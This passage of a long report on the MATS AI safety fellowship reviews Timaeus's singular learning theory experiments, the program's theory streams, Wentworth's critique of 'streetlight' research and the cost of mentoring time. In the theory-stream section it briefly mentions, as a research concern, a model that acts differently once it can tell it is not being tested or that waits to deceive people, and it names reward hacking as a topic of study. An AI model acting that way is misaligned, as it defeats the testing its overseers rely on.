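Two details also don't fit. The estimated LLC stopped rising once lists had more than 32 entries, which may mean that the networks hadn't fully learned the memorizing solution. And under the Bayesian theory, the memorizing solution should always replace ridge regression once there is enough data, because it fits better. But networks with long lists never stopped using ridge regression. Carroll and colleagues suggest that these networks may have lacked capacity or training time, or lost the ability to change, or that gradient descent may differ from Bayesian learning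 here, but their experiments don't settle which explanation is right.

### From complexity to the effects of data

By 2025, Timaeus was also using its sampler to study how training data shapes a network. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, introduced susceptibilities, which measure how part of a network would respond to a slight change in the mix of training data, such as more legal text. Nobody has to retrain the network to find out. The sampler produces many slightly altered copies of it, and the susceptibility is

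χ = −Cov(φ, ΔL)

Here φ is the increase in loss when only that part's weights change, and ΔL is the loss on the new data minus the loss on the old. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise and fall together.

Baker and colleagues computed a version of this for each of the 16 heads in the small language model, using 20,000 tokens from each data source. They then ran a principal component analysis, which finds the main patterns in a large table of numbers. The largest pattern distinguished the beginnings of words from their ends. It accounted for 95% of the variation in the first layer and 99% in the second. The next pattern separated the heads of the induction circuit from all the others in all four networks the team trained from different starting points.

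This is a good result for a method that used no information about which circuit to look for. However, the second pattern accounted for only 1.8% of the variation in the first layer and 0.4% in the second. The team recognized it because earlier work had identified the circuit. Someone studying an unfamiliar network might have dismissed such a small pattern as noise.

Bayesian influence functions use the same sampler to estimate how individual training examples affect a network's predictions. The standard tool, the classical influence function, requires inverting a matrix of second derivatives. This is impossible if some changes to the parameters leave the loss unchanged, as in the network where only ab matters. Researchers get around the problem with corrections and approximations. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid the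 matrix altogether:

BIF(i, j) = −Cov(ℓᵢ, ℓⱼ)

where ℓᵢ and ℓⱼ are the losses on two examples across the sampled networks. If they rise and fall together, the result is negative, which means that giving example i more weight in training should lower the loss on example j.

Kreer and colleagues tested this by retraining a small image classifier on many random subsets of its data and comparing actual losses with predicted ones. The new method did about as well as EK-FAC, a leading approximation of the classical influence function, but took roughly five times as long. It did worse on a language model with 14 million parameters, which the team attributes to the difficulty of sampling in language models.

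The team also applied the method to Pythia-2.8B, an open language model with 2.8 billion parameters. It linked words to their translations, such as "She" and "elle", and numerals to their spellings. For the largest models in the comparison, it was about 100 times faster than EK-FAC. Retraining models of this size many times would have taken too much compute, so the team compared only the speed of the two methods at that scale, not their accuracy.

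### Who did the work?

| Experiment | Who did it | Largest language or regression model |
|---|---|---|
| Stages of training (Hoogland and colleagues) | Timaeus staff, an independent researcher, and researchers at Oxford, Monash and Melbourne | about 3 million parameters |
| Attention heads (Wang and colleagues) | Timaeus staff and Murfet, then at Melbourne | about 3 million |
| Memorization and ridge regression (Carroll and colleagues) | Timaeus staff and researchers at the Gradient Institute, Oxford and Melbourne | 2.65 million |
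| Susceptibilities (Baker and colleagues) | Timaeus staff | 3 million |
| Bayesian influence functions (Kreer and colleagues) | Timaeus staff and researchers at Munich, Colorado and Melbourne | 2.8 billion |

None of the five papers credits MATS in its acknowledgments. Hoogland and George Wang did part of the work on training stages through another program, the AI Futures Fellowship. Murfet had the idea of using the LLC to divide training into stages and coordinated the project.

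The work on influence functions comes closest to the arrangement that MATS tries to create. Hoogland conceived the project and derived the method, and Philipp Kreer led the experiments with support from the Pivotal Fellowship, a different program. The acknowledgments probably understate MATS's influence, since some of the other researchers may have come to Timaeus through MATS, and MATS fellows may have contributed to other studies. But the acknowledgments don't justify crediting MATS with these five results.

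The field also extends beyond Timaeus. Shallow Review's *Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability* estimates that 10 to 50 people work on it full-time, and lists several studies in which researchers with no apparent connection to SLT examine how language models change during training.

### Does the theory explain why networks generalize?

Joar Skalse, an AI safety researcher, published *My criticism of singular learning theory* in 2023. His main objection is that SLT doesn't explain why neural networks generalize, meaning why they do well on data they haven't seen. This is partly because λ depends on how a network is built. An engineer could design a model in which an absurd function occupies a huge region of the parameter space, and a Bayesian learner would favor that function until it had enough data to rule it out. To explain generalization, SLT would also have to show that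 functions with a low λ in real architectures tend to describe the world well.

Supporters of SLT can cite some of the experiments in reply to Skalse. In ResNet18, the training choices that lowered the LLC also improved accuracy on new images. In the regression task with medium-length lists, the solution with the lower LLC was the one that worked for new weights. These results suggest that a low LLC and good generalization occur together in some real networks, but they don't explain why, so Skalse's objection still stands.

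It is less of a problem for developmental interpretability, which mainly depends on the LLC changing when something important changes inside a network. Wang and colleagues could find their multigram circuit without knowing why simple solutions generalize.

Timaeus's agenda assumed that many of the important structures in a network form in phase transitions, sudden changes that researchers could detect and perhaps prevent. At its founding, Timaeus acknowledged a more direct problem, which it called the strongest criticism it knew of: nobody had established how common these transitions are, or whether they make a good target for alignment. The experiments have answered this only for a few structures in small networks. Hoogland and colleagues expect changes to be more gradual in larger models, and expect only major ones, such as gaining the ability to learn from examples in a prompt, to show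 up in the LLC of a whole network. A dangerous capability might depend on a small part of a model and not show up. Refined LLCs could help, but researchers would first have to choose the right part and the right data.

### Did the experiments change the theory?

Mentored projects have produced mixed evidence for the claim that ordinary training follows a rule similar to Watanabe's free energy formula. The formula itself is a mathematical result about Bayesian learning, so the projects could hardly change it. The regression networks switched solutions roughly as the formula suggests, but the falling coefficients and the networks that never left ridge regression are still unexplained. Carroll and colleagues use the term "dynamic internal model selection" for an unknown principle that would play the formula's role in gradient descent. Nobody has yet stated this principle precisely enough to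 predict when a given network will switch solutions.

The research has also led to new mathematics through refined LLCs and susceptibilities, which extend the theory to parts of a network and to changes in data. Baker and colleagues describe a susceptibility as a kind of rate of change of the LLC. These new measures don't depend on the disputed claim about training.

The agenda has moved in the same direction. The first call for fellows was about whether researchers could detect phase transitions and prevent dangerous capabilities from forming. Suggested projects in the later call include using influence functions to improve unlearning, and predicting how much harmful code in the training data will make a model misbehave more generally. These projects are closer to practical safety work, and they could succeed even if phase transitions turn out to be rare.

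### Do the results reach large models?

Only the influence functions have scaled to larger models, and only partly. The most informative findings about the theory come from networks with about 3 million parameters or fewer. The results on Pythia-2.8B, which is still small by 2026 standards, consist of plausible examples and a comparison of computational requirements.

Baker and colleagues don't expect major obstacles to using susceptibilities on larger models, and they give compute figures for models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. But the method needs a separate round of sampling for every part of the network, and a large model has many parts. The quality of the sampling is a more basic concern. Kreer and colleagues write that researchers don't yet have a rigorous way to choose how strongly to pull the sampler back, even though this choice partly defines what they measure. All five experiments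 depend on this kind of sampler, so a fault in it would affect them all, just as a fault in Simplex's regression would affect the projects built on it.

None of the five has detected a dangerous capability or a harmful value as it formed, which was the agenda's original purpose. Induction and bracket matching were good places to start because researchers could check the answers by other means, which may not be possible for a large model's goals.

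MATS fellows might have taken on some of this, but the stream appears to have paused. *Find your fit in AI safety research*, published by MATS, lists Team Shard and the founders of Simplex among the streams for winter 2027, but not Timaeus, Hoogland or Murfet. Timaeus may be recruiting in other ways or return in a later cohort. That winter, a fellow who wanted to work on SLT would have to interest a mentor from another stream.

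## Which theories do not turn into experiments, and does the format favor those that do?

Fellows could work on singular learning theory without knowing much of the mathematics, because software could estimate the theory's central quantity. Some mentors work on theory that has no such quantity, and their fellows mostly produce arguments and proofs. MATS has a Theory track for this work because it assumes that experiments on current models won't settle some of the hardest problems in alignment. It tells applicants that theory outputs "typically have longer time horizons than empirical ones" and that many fellows will still be refining their results after the program ends.

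### Streams built on proof and argument

Abram Demski, an independent researcher, studies when one agent can justifiably trust another. According to MATS's *Abram Demski*, he thinks a safety technique is only as good as the argument that it is safe, and that nobody yet knows how to make such an argument. Observation is less reliable here than in most sciences because an intelligent agent can break a pattern that has always held, sometimes deliberately. A model that behaved well in 10,000 tests might behave differently once it could tell that nobody was testing it.

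Demski starts with a simpler case, an agent that has to trust itself, but even this is hard. Gödel proved that a consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so an agent that trusted only what it could prove would have trouble trusting its own future conclusions. Demski's fellows must be able to read and write proofs, and they work mainly with him rather than with one another. In a more speculative line of research, he guesses what practical advice would follow from a finished theory and looks for machine-learning projects based on it. An experimenter could take up this part of his work most easily.

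Richard Ngo's stream requires no qualifications beyond clear and curious thinking. Ngo believes that existing theories of agency describe single agents much better than groups, and that they barely address agents that model each other's reasoning, threaten each other or merge. He wants an account of intelligence that covers such cases. He visits his fellows about two days a week for open-ended discussion, far more than the usual weekly hour.

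Vanessa Kosoy uses the mathematics of learning to ask what an agent is and how it could learn what someone wants. Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) includes a hypothetical protocol, Physicalist Superimitation, for an AI system that would reliably learn its user's values and act on them. MATS has supported her agenda in the past, but she has also recruited elsewhere. Her page of brief posts, *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform*, lists a February 2025 call to gauge interest in her own mentorship program and a January 2026 call for mentees through PIBBSS.

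ARC wants to explain a network's behavior from its internal structure. One way to do this is mechanistic estimation, which means calculating a number that people would normally estimate by running the network on random inputs. For a single unit, the calculation can be exact. Suppose a unit multiplies its two inputs by 3 and 4, adds the results, and outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. If the inputs are independent and follow a standard normal distribution, the sum has a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5, and the unit's average output is

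5 / √(2π) ≈ 1.99

Averaging the outputs for 10,000 random inputs would typically give an error of about 0.03. That is good enough for an average, but sampling works badly for rare events. If a network does something harmful on one input in a million, 100,000 random inputs will miss the problem about 90% of the time. A calculation from the weights could in principle still reveal it. But the next layer's inputs are no longer independent or normally distributed, so the simple formula fails and errors from any approximation can build up.

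A related stream in London, which MATS describes as "theoretical in flavour", offers projects on mechanistic estimation and heuristic explanations of mathematical statements. A heuristic explanation gives a reason to expect a statement to be true without proving it. Fellows can also study the theory of such arguments, including how far one can assume that a striking mathematical pattern has an explanation.

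MATS accepts papers, technical reports, conceptual write-ups and formal results from theory fellows. Its descriptions of the theory streams cover what new fellows will work on but don't list what earlier fellows finished, so it's hard to compare their output with that of the experimental streams. One conceptual write-up, David Udell's overview of shard theory, made another researcher's theory easier to understand but didn't test it.

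### Why the work is hard to divide

Simplex could give its fellows a formula and a regression to apply, but a theory fellow often has to work out what to formalize, which MATS treats as part of the research. The London stream prefers applicants who can do productive research without a formal problem statement, though it expects them to settle on one problem by the third week.

Parallel projects are riskier when they are theoretical. If two fellows prove theorems from the same definition of trust and the definition turns out to be wrong, both may have to start again. An experiment that goes badly usually still produces a measurement, while a failed proof may leave nothing others can use. The fellow may understand the problem much better afterward, but that is hard to present at a symposium.

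Kosoy's agenda is a partial exception. According to a later review of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, the agenda has more "shovel-ready" open problems than researchers, and a shortage of competent researchers limits progress. A mature mathematical theory can therefore supply many problems at once, but only people who have learned the theory can work on them. A fellow who spends two months learning it has little time left in a 12-week program.

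### How many theory streams are there?

For winter 2027, MATS lists six streams under Theory and 34 under Empirical. Four of the six appear under both: Simplex; Patrick Butlin; Andrew Saxe and Nischal Mainali; and Shafi Goldwasser and Orr Paradise. The other two, ARC and Ngo, are not listed under Empirical. Neither Demski nor Kosoy is on the list. Seven of the empirical streams are about biosecurity, but without them empirical streams still outnumber theory streams by more than four to one.

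The overlap is partly due to method. Goldwasser and Paradise study when AI systems can prove that their outputs are correct, and their papers often combine a theorem with an experiment. Saxe and Mainali build simplified mathematical models of deep learning phenomena such as reward hacking, where an AI system finds an unintended way to earn reward. Theorists like these can recruit from both pools of applicants, while Ngo can recruit only from the smaller one.

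MATS began with theory alone, but by the summer of 2023 it described itself as principally a program for "prosaic" alignment, meaning research that assumes AI will continue to be built with roughly current methods. It thought projects that often "touch reality" tended to have the highest expected value. It supported more speculative agendas mainly for their exploration value and as a hedge. That summer, these included agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents are and how they reason.

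Rocket and colleagues report that 52% of the presentations in the following winter's cohort featured interpretability. By summer 2025, MATS had six tracks, none of them for theory. The closest covered agency, including how to model optimal agents and how they interact. An early list of 46 mentors for winter 2026 included Hoogland, Murfet and both founders of Simplex, but not Demski, Ngo or Kosoy.

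Theory has since regained its own track, which had eight streams in autumn 2026, including Demski's, and six for winter 2027. That drop could easily be chance. Over the whole period, though, MATS has gone from a program for theory to one where theory is a small part, and most of the remaining theory is closely tied to experiments.

### Wentworth's argument

John Wentworth, who has mentored at MATS himself, thinks the same thing has happened across the field and that it is a disaster. Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) compares most alignment researchers to a drunk man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. His main explanation, published that December, is about which newcomers stay:

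1. Two new researchers, Alice and Bob, join a program like MATS or get a short grant. Alice chooses to work on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows even when the evidence people can see is misleading. Bob chooses debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge who is right.
2. After a few months, Alice understands why her problem is hard and correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere. Bob has some toy results.
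3. Alice moves to technical governance, or burns out, or loses her funding because she has nothing to show. Bob feels that he is making progress and continues, and funders keep paying him.
4. Nobody can easily measure whether Bob's work makes AI safer, but anyone can see that he has results. Funding therefore follows the results.
5. As this happens to many people, most of the field ends up working on whatever is easy, whether or not it matters.

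A small calculation shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose 50 newcomers choose theory and 50 choose experiments, and all their projects are equally valuable. At each funding review, 80% of the experimenters and 20% of the theorists have something to show, and only they continue. After two reviews, 32 experimenters and 2 theorists remain, even if nobody believes that theory is worthless.

Peter Barnett, a MATS alumnus, had a real career that resembles Alice's. He did research in empirical agent foundations at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and then moved to technical governance. In the discussion under Rocket and colleagues' retrospective, a MATS organizer regretted that the earlier research by Barnett, Vivek Hebbar and three others hadn't continued at MIRI. But MIRI was changing direction, so it isn't clear that Barnett left the problem because he had nothing to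 show.

Wentworth also describes a psychological cause, using a third newcomer, Carol. She reaches the hard part of Alice's problem, sees no way to begin and turns back to something easier almost without noticing. She might then tell herself that the easier version is useful progress, or that future AI systems will solve the rest. Wentworth blames recruitment. He thinks student groups in the effective altruism movement have brought in too many ordinary science undergraduates. He would rather recruit people with roughly the technical knowledge of a physics postdoc, because they can borrow tools from other fields, and have them form a mostly separate community.

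### The replies

Leo Gao, an AI researcher, accused Wentworth of a "nirvana fallacy", rejecting useful work because it isn't a complete solution. In the comments on *The Field of AI Alignment*, he compared Wentworth to the language and vision researchers who dismissed neural networks as shallow pattern matching, many of them long after the networks had begun to succeed. He also pointed out that some of the most important papers on large language models attracted little attention when they came out. Neither popularity nor an expert's sense of which work addresses the real problem is a good guide to importance.

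Wentworth accepted that most work in any field is bad, but complained that in alignment the bad work spreads best. He proposed judging research by whether it would still be relevant once someone had solved the rest of the problem, with all the changes that would involve. When Gao suggested that interpretability might pass this test, Wentworth largely agreed. He said that with about ten times as much time as the field seems to have, interpretability would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems.

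This concession weakens the argument as a criticism of MATS. Interpretability was the most experimental part of the program's early growth and featured in more than half of the presentations in winter 2023–24. Wentworth still thinks most interpretability research is bad, but if the selection pressures there are tolerable, a move from proofs to experiments isn't enough to show that a field has gone wrong.

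Other commenters questioned whether Alice was right to give up. One argued that theoretical objections to debate and to eliciting latent knowledge apply to the worst case, and that a combination of imperfect methods might still work in practice. On this view, Alice has mistaken the first serious obstacle for proof that the problem can't be solved.

Another objection is that theorists often can't tell whether they are making progress. A long chain of abstract reasoning can go wrong at any step, and people may not notice the error without contact with real systems. Adam Shai of Simplex makes a similar point from the theorist's side. He thinks people who disagree with mainstream research should turn their ideas into something tangible, mainly to check themselves, because it is easy to be fooled by a beautiful idea.

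Some replies supported Wentworth. One commenter noted that Darwin and Einstein went years without publishable results on their main questions. Another agreed but said it's hard to decide whom to fund if good work shows no results for years. A physics doctoral student, the kind of person Wentworth wants to recruit, wrote that applying to MATS was the only obvious next step but seemed like a good way to end up doing streetlight research. If other physicists feel the same, theory loses some of its best candidates before they apply.

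Kosoy liked the post but thought it left out the history of MIRI, which pioneered agent foundations and later more or less declared defeat. Many people concluded from this that any similar approach was doomed. This is a different explanation for the decline of theory, and it requires no bias toward easy problems.

A hostile review added to *The Field of AI Alignment* more than a year later claims that Wentworth was wrong about the technical background of MATS scholars. It also argues that much of what he calls streetlighting is a sensible choice to prioritize problems that people can make progress on. A more favorable review praises his account of how people avoid hard problems, but its author thinks good alignment research can also come from curiosity and well-developed taste, without trying to solve the whole problem directly.

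### Connectors and Iterators

In the winter and spring of 2024, MATS staff interviewed 31 researchers, funders and other leading figures about the kinds of people the field needed. Their report, *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (yams, Jones and colleagues, 2024), described three types. Connectors, such as Evan Hubinger and Alex Turner, link theory to experiment and choose experiments based on their own high-level ideas. Iterators, such as Neel Nanda, are strong experimenters who advance an established line of research through quick cycles of testing. Amplifiers mainly make other people more effective, often as managers.

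AI companies wanted Iterators most, because their safety teams had a long list of experiments to run. Small organizations usually wanted them too, because the founder was typically a single Connector pursuing one idea, who had little use for someone with a different one. Funders of independent researchers preferred proposals within a few established directions to many speculative new ones. Only academics showed somewhat more interest in Connectors.

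According to yams and colleagues, an Iterator with proven technical ability can become useful fairly quickly if given a problem and a community. A Connector needs much longer, and develops mainly by discussing AI safety with experienced people who have little time to spare. Doing this for many people, "with few outputs along the way", is very expensive. Plenty of aspiring Connectors were applying to programs like MATS, but there was too little demand for them.

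Ryan Kidd has since said that the share of strong Connectors in each cohort seems to have fallen, while their total number has generally risen as the program has grown. He attributes the falling share to a pivot from theoretical to empirical mentors and agendas, and the rising number to MATS's efforts to select mentors with diverse research. This was Kidd's impression, and he didn't publish a count.

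In the same discussion, a critic argued that the best-funded organizations want people who can execute machine-learning research, so a program whose graduates they hire will come to select for that skill. Kidd agreed that more and more mentors care mainly about execution, but he thinks this is good.

The number of Connectors MATS admits is also a poor measure of how much theoretical work it supports. Most Connectors can design and run experiments, and Turner's stream now consists almost entirely of empirical projects. MATS could admit more Connectors every year without admitting anyone to work on proofs about trust.

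When MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, organizations still strongly preferred Iterators. But most of the technical ones expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI systems took over more of the routine work of running experiments. Kidd has suggested that this automation could also make Connectors' theories easier to test. If both are right, theorists may need fellows less to run experiments and more to help decide what to test.

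### Harmful selection or good judgment?

Wentworth's model explains why a field would move toward easy problems, but it doesn't show that the move is a mistake. He acknowledges this and refers readers to earlier essays for the claim that most current work misses the important problems. A field would also fund experimenters and lose theorists if its members had correctly learned that experiments teach more.

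The two explanations differ in why theorists stop. The field learns something when they stop because they found a flaw in the theory, or because an experiment answers their question better than a proof would, but not when a funding decision simply comes before the proof is finished. Turner left theory for mixed reasons. He wanted experimental evidence first because he thought it would teach him more, but he was also burned out, which isn't evidence about the value of theory.

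Most MATS fellows go on to the extension phase, so selection at that stage can't remove many theorists. Admission is much stricter. In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an interview with Kidd on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, a host describes some tangible research output as a practical requirement for getting in. MATS is also selective about mentors. Kidd says it accepted all of its prospective mentors in summer 2022 but only 27% for winter 2026. MATS could check whether it turned down theorists more often than experimenters whom its expert advisers had rated equally highly. A large gap would suggest that visible results count for more than the experts think they should. Finding no gap would be less informative, because many of the experts presumably built their own careers on visible results.

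In 2023, MATS explained why it prefers experiments, so the preference is at least partly deliberate. But even if researchers learn more from the average experiment than from the average proof, the next researcher might still add more by working on theory, because so few people do. MATS would need to compare what one more fellow would achieve in each kind of stream, which it can't work out from a ranking of the two methods.

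The deadlines are harder to defend, because MATS knows that theory takes longer yet gives theory fellows the same deadlines as everyone else. A program could reasonably decide that six theory streams are enough and still give their fellows more time. One mentor wants fellows to think deeply but has pointed out that projects with visible results help their careers most. For a recent cohort, this mentor chose people who seemed happy to spend the whole program thinking without feeling much pressure to produce anything.

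Longer funding would be a more direct test. Kidd has said he would like some scholars to be able to explore for one to two years without applying for grants every six months, and MATS's new residencies are about that long. If MATS gave several residencies to theorists without requiring early results, it could see whether experimenters later used the resulting definitions and theorems. If hardly any did, the current balance would look more like good judgment.

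Researchers could also test the experiments against Demski's worry about intelligent agents by recording which findings about one generation of models still hold for the next, more capable one. If most do, experiments on current models are probably worthwhile. If many fail, particularly findings about honesty or cooperation, the case for proofs becomes stronger. Even a long record of success wouldn't fully answer Demski, because a model waiting for the right moment to deceive people would fit the earlier pattern until then.

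## How many projects can one theorist supervise?

Even a theory that suggests dozens of good experiments has only one or two people who can supervise them. In winter 2023–24, Rocket and colleagues asked fellows how long their mentors spent communicating with them each week. The median answer was 2 hours and the mean was 3, which suggests that a few fellows got much more time than the rest. At the median, a mentor with three fellows would spend 6 hours a week communicating with them, not counting time spent alone thinking about their work.

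Much of this time would otherwise have gone to the mentors' own research. Of the mentors, 95% said another fellow would have slowed down their own projects, and 20% said it would have left them less time for their other fellows. The second figure is smaller but more worrying for project quality, because some mentors had already reached the point where each new fellow made things worse for the others.

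Newer figures are similar, but they come from program descriptions, not surveys. MATS's *Program Overview* gives about one to two hours a week with the mentor, and the page for summer 2026 promises at least one hour. In *What I like about MATS and research management*, a research manager from the London office describes the default as a weekly 30-minute meeting. Averages may not describe many individual mentors. Rocket, Gil and colleagues surveyed the summer 2023 cohort and found two groups of mentors, one of which spent much more time with fellows than the other.

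Fellows in winter 2023–24 gave their mentors an average rating of 8.1 out of 10, but some wanted more help. One said their mentor knew the project only at a high level. This fellow liked the freedom and called the mentor brilliant, but got much of the day-to-day guidance from another fellow and a research manager. Another, who worked remotely, mostly gave updates in the 20-to-30-minute meetings of the last weeks. A fellow can admire a mentor who doesn't have time to check the work, so the high rating is weak evidence that supervision was adequate. In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, the mentors who had provided less value generally had very limited time or less mentoring experience.

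Most mentors don't ask for large groups. For winter 2024–25, MATS had 87 prospective mentors, who wanted 223 fellows in total, or about 2.6 each. It had only about 80 places, so places limited the cohort more than the mentors' time did. But a theorist who wants to test one theory faster can't use the other mentors' spare time.

### What six fellows cost

Turner and Cloud say that they each meet every fellow for about 45 minutes a week. If they have six fellows, the meetings take each of them

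6 × 0.75 = 4.5 hours a week

and each fellow gets 90 minutes. If each mentor also spends an hour per fellow reading drafts and looking at results, the total rises to 10.5 hours, more than a quarter of a normal working week. Cloud does this on top of a job at Anthropic. MATS now lists Turner as an independent researcher, which may give him more time.

A second mentor doesn't save the first any time if both meet every fellow. Dividing the fellows between them would cut each mentor's meetings to 2.25 hours, but each fellow would get half as much attention.

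In practice, the team's meetings may be shorter than this. *MATS 9 retrospective and advice*, written by a fellow from early 2026, describes one weekly update of just under an hour, shared with a teammate. The mentors were otherwise busy by default and answered questions on Slack when they had a moment. Three pairs on this schedule would need a little under three hours of meetings a week.

Timaeus relies more on group meetings. According to MATS, the whole team meets both mentors every week, and each fellow also meets at least one of them individually every other week. The listing doesn't give the length of these meetings. If the group meeting lasts 90 minutes, the individual ones last 45, and the mentors share the individual ones equally, six fellows cost each mentor

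1.5 + (6 × 0.75) / 4 ≈ 2.6 hours a week

The division by 4 accounts for each fellow having an individual meeting only every second week and the two mentors splitting those meetings. Doubling the number of fellows raises the total to about 3.8 hours, while on Turner and Cloud's schedule it would rise from 4.5 to 9 hours.

Two other mentors describe their schedules on MATS's page for summer 2026. Abram Demski offers each fellow an hour a week and holds a two-hour group meeting. Arthur Conmy, whose stream evaluates interpretability techniques, schedules an hour of group meetings and adds individual ones when they seem useful.

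| Stream | Hours in scheduled meetings per mentor, 6 fellows | 12 fellows |
|---|---|---|
| Conmy | 1 | 1 |
| Timaeus (with the assumed lengths) | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| Turner and Cloud | 4.5 | 9 |
| Demski | 8 | 14 |

Group meetings appear to take little time here partly because the table counts only the mentor's hours. In a 90-minute meeting, each fellow gets 15 minutes to discuss their work if there are six fellows, but only seven and a half if there are twelve. Seven and a half minutes is very little time to work out why an experiment failed, though it may be enough to report that one worked.

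Demski's stream is the most theoretical of the four and takes the most mentor time, as one would expect if his fellows need help with the ideas themselves, which teammates are less able to give. ARC's fellows are in a similar position, meeting their mentor for at least an hour a week and often for two or three, but ARC has several mentors to share the work.

A mentor can also have fewer projects than fellows. In winter 2023–24, Neel Nanda took 10 fellows, who had started their projects in pairs. If they all stayed in pairs, he had five projects to follow. Deciding where a project should go next takes about as long with two fellows as with one, so adding a fellow to an existing project takes less of a mentor's time than starting a new project. Nanda had also chosen these 10 from 30 people after about a month of remote training, which ended with a two-week research sprint. These fellows probably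 needed less supervision than most, but selecting them took a lot of his time.

### What can a theorist hand over?

Other fellows can provide much of the engineering help. Timaeus expects its fellows to arrange debugging calls with teammates, and the mentors help with obstacles that remain. Fellows also learn from people outside their stream. The early-2026 fellow avoided two dead ends because people at dinner happened to know that other researchers were already working on the same ideas. In the 2024 alumni survey, 82% called their peers the most valuable part of MATS or a significant part of its value, compared with 72% for mentorship.

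Research managers can track progress. MATS first tried this in autumn 2023 with one mentor, Ethan Perez. Until then, its support staff had coached fellows but hadn't usually talked to mentors. An employee met each of Perez's fellows every week and asked how the project was going, what was holding it up, whether they needed more computing power and whether they had any feedback for him. Perez got a summary, which he said provided "almost all of the value" of his own individual check-ins. MATS extended the arrangement to most of the next cohort.

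A research manager can also learn things that a fellow wouldn't tell a mentor. Mentors help decide who continues to the extension phase, so fellows have a reason to hide problems from them. One mentor in the winter survey said the research manager's meetings had brought up small doubts and dissatisfactions that the mentor would otherwise have noticed much later or not at all. That manager also helped structure the fellow's reports, which let the mentor concentrate on the content.

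Judging what a result means for the theory is much harder to delegate. Suppose a fellow at Timaeus finds that the local learning coefficient falls during training when the theory suggests it should rise. The fall might be a real problem for the theory, or it might come from the sampler drifting too far from the trained parameters or from weights that have gone to zero. A research manager can report the fall and a good engineer can check the code, but choosing between the explanations requires someone who knows the mathematics and has seen the sampler fail before.

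The person who works out what a result means for the theory doesn't have to be the theorist. In the maze project, Peli Grietzer, not Turner, suggested what the cheese vector was doing, which changed what the experiment implied about shards. But Grietzer knew the theory and the network well, and many fellows spend most of a program reaching that level of knowledge.

There is some evidence that outside reviewers and mentors judge fellows differently. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?*, an unsigned analysis, compares reviewers' grades of fellows' research plans with mentors' evaluations of the same fellows in three successive cohorts. The rank correlations were 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 unrelated ones. The grades predicted who would publish no better than they predicted mentors' evaluations. Reviewers may be looking for something else,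 such as how much a project could reduce risk, while mentors care more about how well the fellow carries it out. The comparison also isn't specific to theory. Still, it suggests that a sensible outsider might not choose the same projects as a theorist.

### How much time do research managers save?

Research managers save mentors less time than Perez's comment suggests. In the winter 2023–24 survey, mentors estimated that research management had given them a median of 4 more productive hours over the 10 weeks, and a mean of 8.9. That is 24 minutes a week at the median and 53 at the mean, which a few large estimates probably pulled up. Another fellow on Turner and Cloud's schedule would take 45 minutes a week of each mentor's time in meetings alone, so the median saving would cover about half of those meetings and the mean saving would just cover them.

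The savings are small partly because research managers often do work that the mentor would have left undone. When Rocket and colleagues asked mentors whether they would have spent the extra time with their fellows themselves, 57% said "probably not", 36% said "probably yes" and 7% said "almost certainly yes". Most of the benefit therefore went to the fellows, who reported gaining about 1,200 productive hours in total, compared with about 130 for the mentors. Research management improves each project but doesn't let a theorist supervise many more.

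These estimates are very rough. The median fellow reported gaining 10 hours and accomplishing 10% more than they would have otherwise. Ten hours is only 2.5% of a 10-week program at 40 hours a week, so the two answers are hard to reconcile unless the extra hours were unusually productive. Mentors and fellows were also guessing how a program they had just finished would have gone without one of its parts.

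One research manager can follow more projects than a theorist, because the job requires less depth in each. A former research manager reports in *Why AI safety researchers should consider a contract* that they covered six research groups in MARS, another AI safety program, in winter 2025–26. Research managers are less able to help when a project gets stuck on a research question. In the winter survey, 40% of the mentors who had a research manager said that more research experience would make the manager better at the job. MATS planned to give such experience more weight in hiring, which should help with experimental design, but much less with a theory that only a few people understand.

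### Can theorists train their own replacements?

The very large shared stream that many mentors joined in summer 2026 shows how far co-mentoring can go. Each project has a primary mentor, who makes the main decisions, and may have co-mentors, who join meetings as needed and are sometimes just as involved. Some teams also meet without any mentor. If one mentor is busy, others could judge whether an experiment on, say, monitoring a model's reasoning was worth continuing, because the stream isn't built around one person's theory. Someone like Demski has far fewer people who could make that judgment in his place.

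Former fellows are the obvious candidates to become mentors, since they have already spent months with the theory. Suppose a program starts with one theorist, every mentor takes six fellows a year, and one of those six becomes a mentor the next year. The number of fellows then doubles annually, from 6 to 12 to 24, and reaches ten times the original number in a little over three years.

This requires the new mentors to keep working on the theory, and the best-known ones haven't. Alex Cloud became Turner's co-mentor but led research that hardly tests shard theory, and Jesse Hoogland left Evan Hubinger's stream to start his own agenda. Both are successes for MATS, which wants more research leaders, but a theorist who wants more people working on one theory would have gained little from either. Vanessa Kosoy, however, reported that through an earlier cohort she "got a researcher hired" to work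 on her agenda.

Mentors also need practice. One mentor in the winter survey estimated that MATS had sped up their development as a mentor by three to six months, and planned to take two or three interns the following summer instead of one or two. On average, mentors reported an 18% improvement in mentoring ability, though it is unclear exactly what that figure means. A former fellow would presumably also start with one or two people, so the doubling in the example is optimistic.

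SPAR, the part-time program, offers a smaller first step. It accepts MATS fellows as mentors if they propose a project close to their own research. The people on each project spend between 5 and 100 hours a week on it in total. For example, a fellow who had learned to estimate the local learning coefficient could supervise a small test of it there and still ask a theorist about the results.

### Do larger research groups produce more?

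Cook, Grange and Eyre-Walker (2015), in *Research groups*, compared group size with output for 398 principal investigators in the life sciences in the United Kingdom. Larger groups published more papers, but groups twice the size published less than twice as many. Group size was only extremely weakly related to the number of citations. On these figures, several small groups would publish more than one large group with the same total number of people.

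Even this may overstate what an extra person contributes. Successful scientists attract more money and applicants, so some leaders of large groups would probably have published more than their colleagues anyway.

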